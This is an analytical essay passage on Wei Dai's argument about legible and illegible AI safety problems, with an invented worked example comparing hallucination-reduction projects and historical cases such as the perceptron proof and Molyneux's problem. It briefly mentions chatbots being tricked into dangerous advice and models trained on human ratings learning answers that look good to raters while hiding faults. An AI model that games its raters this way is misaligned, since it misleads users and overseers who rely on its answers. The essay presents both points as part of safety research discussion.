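Many commenters on *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* question whether leaders really delay releases because of legible problems. One points out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, had called itself "MechaHitler". One contract is weak evidence about how companies decide on releases. Dai answers that readers can replace "legible problems" with "problems that are likely to delay a release", and the conclusion still follows. This preserves the argument but limits it to problems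 that would have delayed a release, since solving any others would not speed one up.

Another reply uses this point to defend work on the documents that tell a model how to behave. Anthropic would be very unlikely to slow down because such a document was mediocre, so a philosopher who improves it makes AI safer without speeding up its development. The same writer adds that a problem often becomes easier to solve once it is legible, because researchers can then reproduce it in an experiment and test remedies. Abandoning the problem at that stage would waste the best opportunity to solve it.

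Dai mentions an objection from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, that people may have to solve legible problems first to gain the knowledge they need for less legible ones. For example, learning to make today's models follow instructions may be a step towards controlling far more capable ones. Dai replies that there may be even less legible problems that would be safer and more valuable to work on.

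Work on a legible problem can also reveal that the problem is worse than leaders thought. If people keep tricking chatbots into giving dangerous advice despite each new defence researchers invent, that is a reason for caution. Dai's reasoning applies to solutions, especially apparent ones, but not to research that exposes a failure.

Some commenters are more pessimistic than Dai. One argues that progress on legible problems often makes illegible ones worse, citing the training of models on human ratings. A plausible reason is that a model can learn to give answers that look good to raters but have faults they can't see.

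Hallucination is one of the most legible problems in AI, since judges fine lawyers over it. If fear of false answers were holding back the use of AI in hospitals, a cure would speed up its adoption there. It is less clear that a cure would lead companies to release the more powerful systems that worry Dai any sooner, because they have kept releasing models that hallucinate. A historian with access to company records could test his argument by finding out which unsolved problems had delayed which releases. Without such evidence, Dai's argument is a good reason to spend more on explaining neglected problems, which costs little, but a weak reason to stop work on hallucination.

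### Two projects compared

A worked example can show what these disagreements turn on. All the numbers in it are invented. A chatbot gives a million false answers a year, and each does $10 of harm. Its users spend another $50 million a year checking its answers. A funder can afford one of two projects, which cost the same:

- The ambitious project has a 2 per cent chance of eliminating false answers, after which nobody has to check them. Success would save $60 million a year.
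- The modest project has a 60 per cent chance of halving the number of false answers, but users still have to check. Success would save $5 million a year.

A project's expected value is its saving multiplied by its chance of success. This comes to $1.2 million a year for the ambitious project and $3 million for the modest one. The table shows how the result changes with the assumptions.

| Assumption | Ambitious project | Modest project |
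|---|---|---|
| As described | $1.2 million | $3 million |
| Checking costs $200 million a year instead of $50 million | $4.2 million | $3 million |
| A theorem rules out the ambitious goal | $0 | $3 million |
| Success of either project adds half a percentage point to the yearly chance of a $1 billion accident | $1.1 million | $0 |

The second row is the best case for aiming at a complete solution. If the chance of any error means people have to check every answer, halving the errors saves them little work. The last row represents Dai's worry. Half a per cent of $1 billion is $5 million, which cancels all the modest project's savings.

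The same example can show what meeting Yampolskiy's demand would be worth. Suppose the 2 per cent is the product of a 20 per cent chance that the ambitious goal is achievable and a 10 per cent chance that the project succeeds if it is. Before choosing, the funder could pay for a study that settles whether the goal is achievable. If it is, the funder should choose the ambitious project, which is then worth 10 per cent of $60 million, or $6 million a year. If it isn't, the funder should choose the modest project, worth $3 million a year. The study therefore raises the funder's expected benefit from $3 million to $3.6 million a year, a gain of $600,000 a year.

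The study is worth paying for only if its result could change the decision. If the ambitious project had a 4 per cent chance of success even when the goal was achievable, it would be worth at most $2.4 million a year, and the funder would choose the modest project whatever the study found. Real studies of solvability may also take decades without settling the question.

Real funders do not know these probabilities, and experts' estimates of them often differ by a factor of ten or more. If the estimate for the ambitious project were 20 per cent instead of 2 per cent, the project would be worth $12 million a year and would become the better choice. When estimates vary this much, it is sensible to divide the money between several projects and see which ones make progress.

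### Signs that a problem is in the wrong category

A theorem can lead people to give up on a problem that it does not cover. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert pointed out that a perceptron, an early neural network with a single layer, can't tell whether two inputs, each 0 or 1, differ. Such a network multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds the results and outputs 1 if the total is above a threshold. When both inputs are 0, the total is 0 and the output must be 0, so the threshold can't be negative. When only one input is 1, the output must be 1, so each weight must be above the threshold. Because the threshold isn't negative, the sum of the two weights is also above it, and the network wrongly outputs 1 when both inputs are 1.

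A second layer solves the problem. One unit detects that at least one input is 1, another detects that both are, and a final unit outputs 1 only if the first is active and the second is not. According to a passage quoted in the discussion of Dai's essay, the 1969 result stopped research on neural networks for ten years. Another commenter corrects part of this account, noting that the modern method of training networks with several layers dates from 1970 but was first used on neural networks in 1982. The proof was correct, but it applied only to networks with one layer. When a system seems to do something a theorem rules out, the first thing to check is which of the theorem's assumptions the system breaks.

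The opposite mistake is to keep looking for a method when the goal is impossible. A common warning sign is that every fix creates a new, equally large problem. In the fairness example, each adjustment to the risk scores makes one comparison fairer and another less fair. This pattern doesn't prove that the goal is impossible, but it is a good reason to start looking for a proof.

When a problem has been proved intractable in the worst case, engineers can test whether this matters in practice by measuring how computing time grows on the cases people care about. For example, they could time a search for circuits on trained networks of increasing size. If adding ten parts made the search about a thousand times slower, as it does when a program tests every group of parts, the worst-case proofs would be a fair guide to practice. If doubling the number of parts only doubled the time, the search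 would be tractable for those networks, even if it were intractable for specially constructed ones.

A problem that looks philosophical may have an experimental answer, and it stops being purely philosophical once the two sides can name a result that would change their minds. In 1688 William Molyneux asked the philosopher John Locke whether a man born blind, who could tell a cube from a sphere by touch, would recognise them by sight if he gained it. Philosophers argued about this for three centuries. In 2011 Richard Held and colleagues reported a test on five young people in India who had just had surgery for blindness from birth or early infancy. They could match objects by sight alone or by touch alone, but did little better than chance at matching what they saw with what they had felt. Some philosophers still dispute whether the patients could see clearly enough for a fair test, but that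 is a disagreement about how to run the experiment.

Researchers who treat a problem as institutional may blame a missing rule when the obstacle is technical. Google's Gemini 4 Argon achieved a low hallucination rate while many benchmarks still rewarded guessing, which suggests that one company can make progress without an industry-wide agreement. But the evidence is ambiguous, because Artificial Analysis's main ranking already included a hallucination test. The test would be clearer if all the major benchmarks penalised wrong answers and customers accepted more abstentions. If models still invented birthdays then, developers would need a better way to detect which dates a model has learned.
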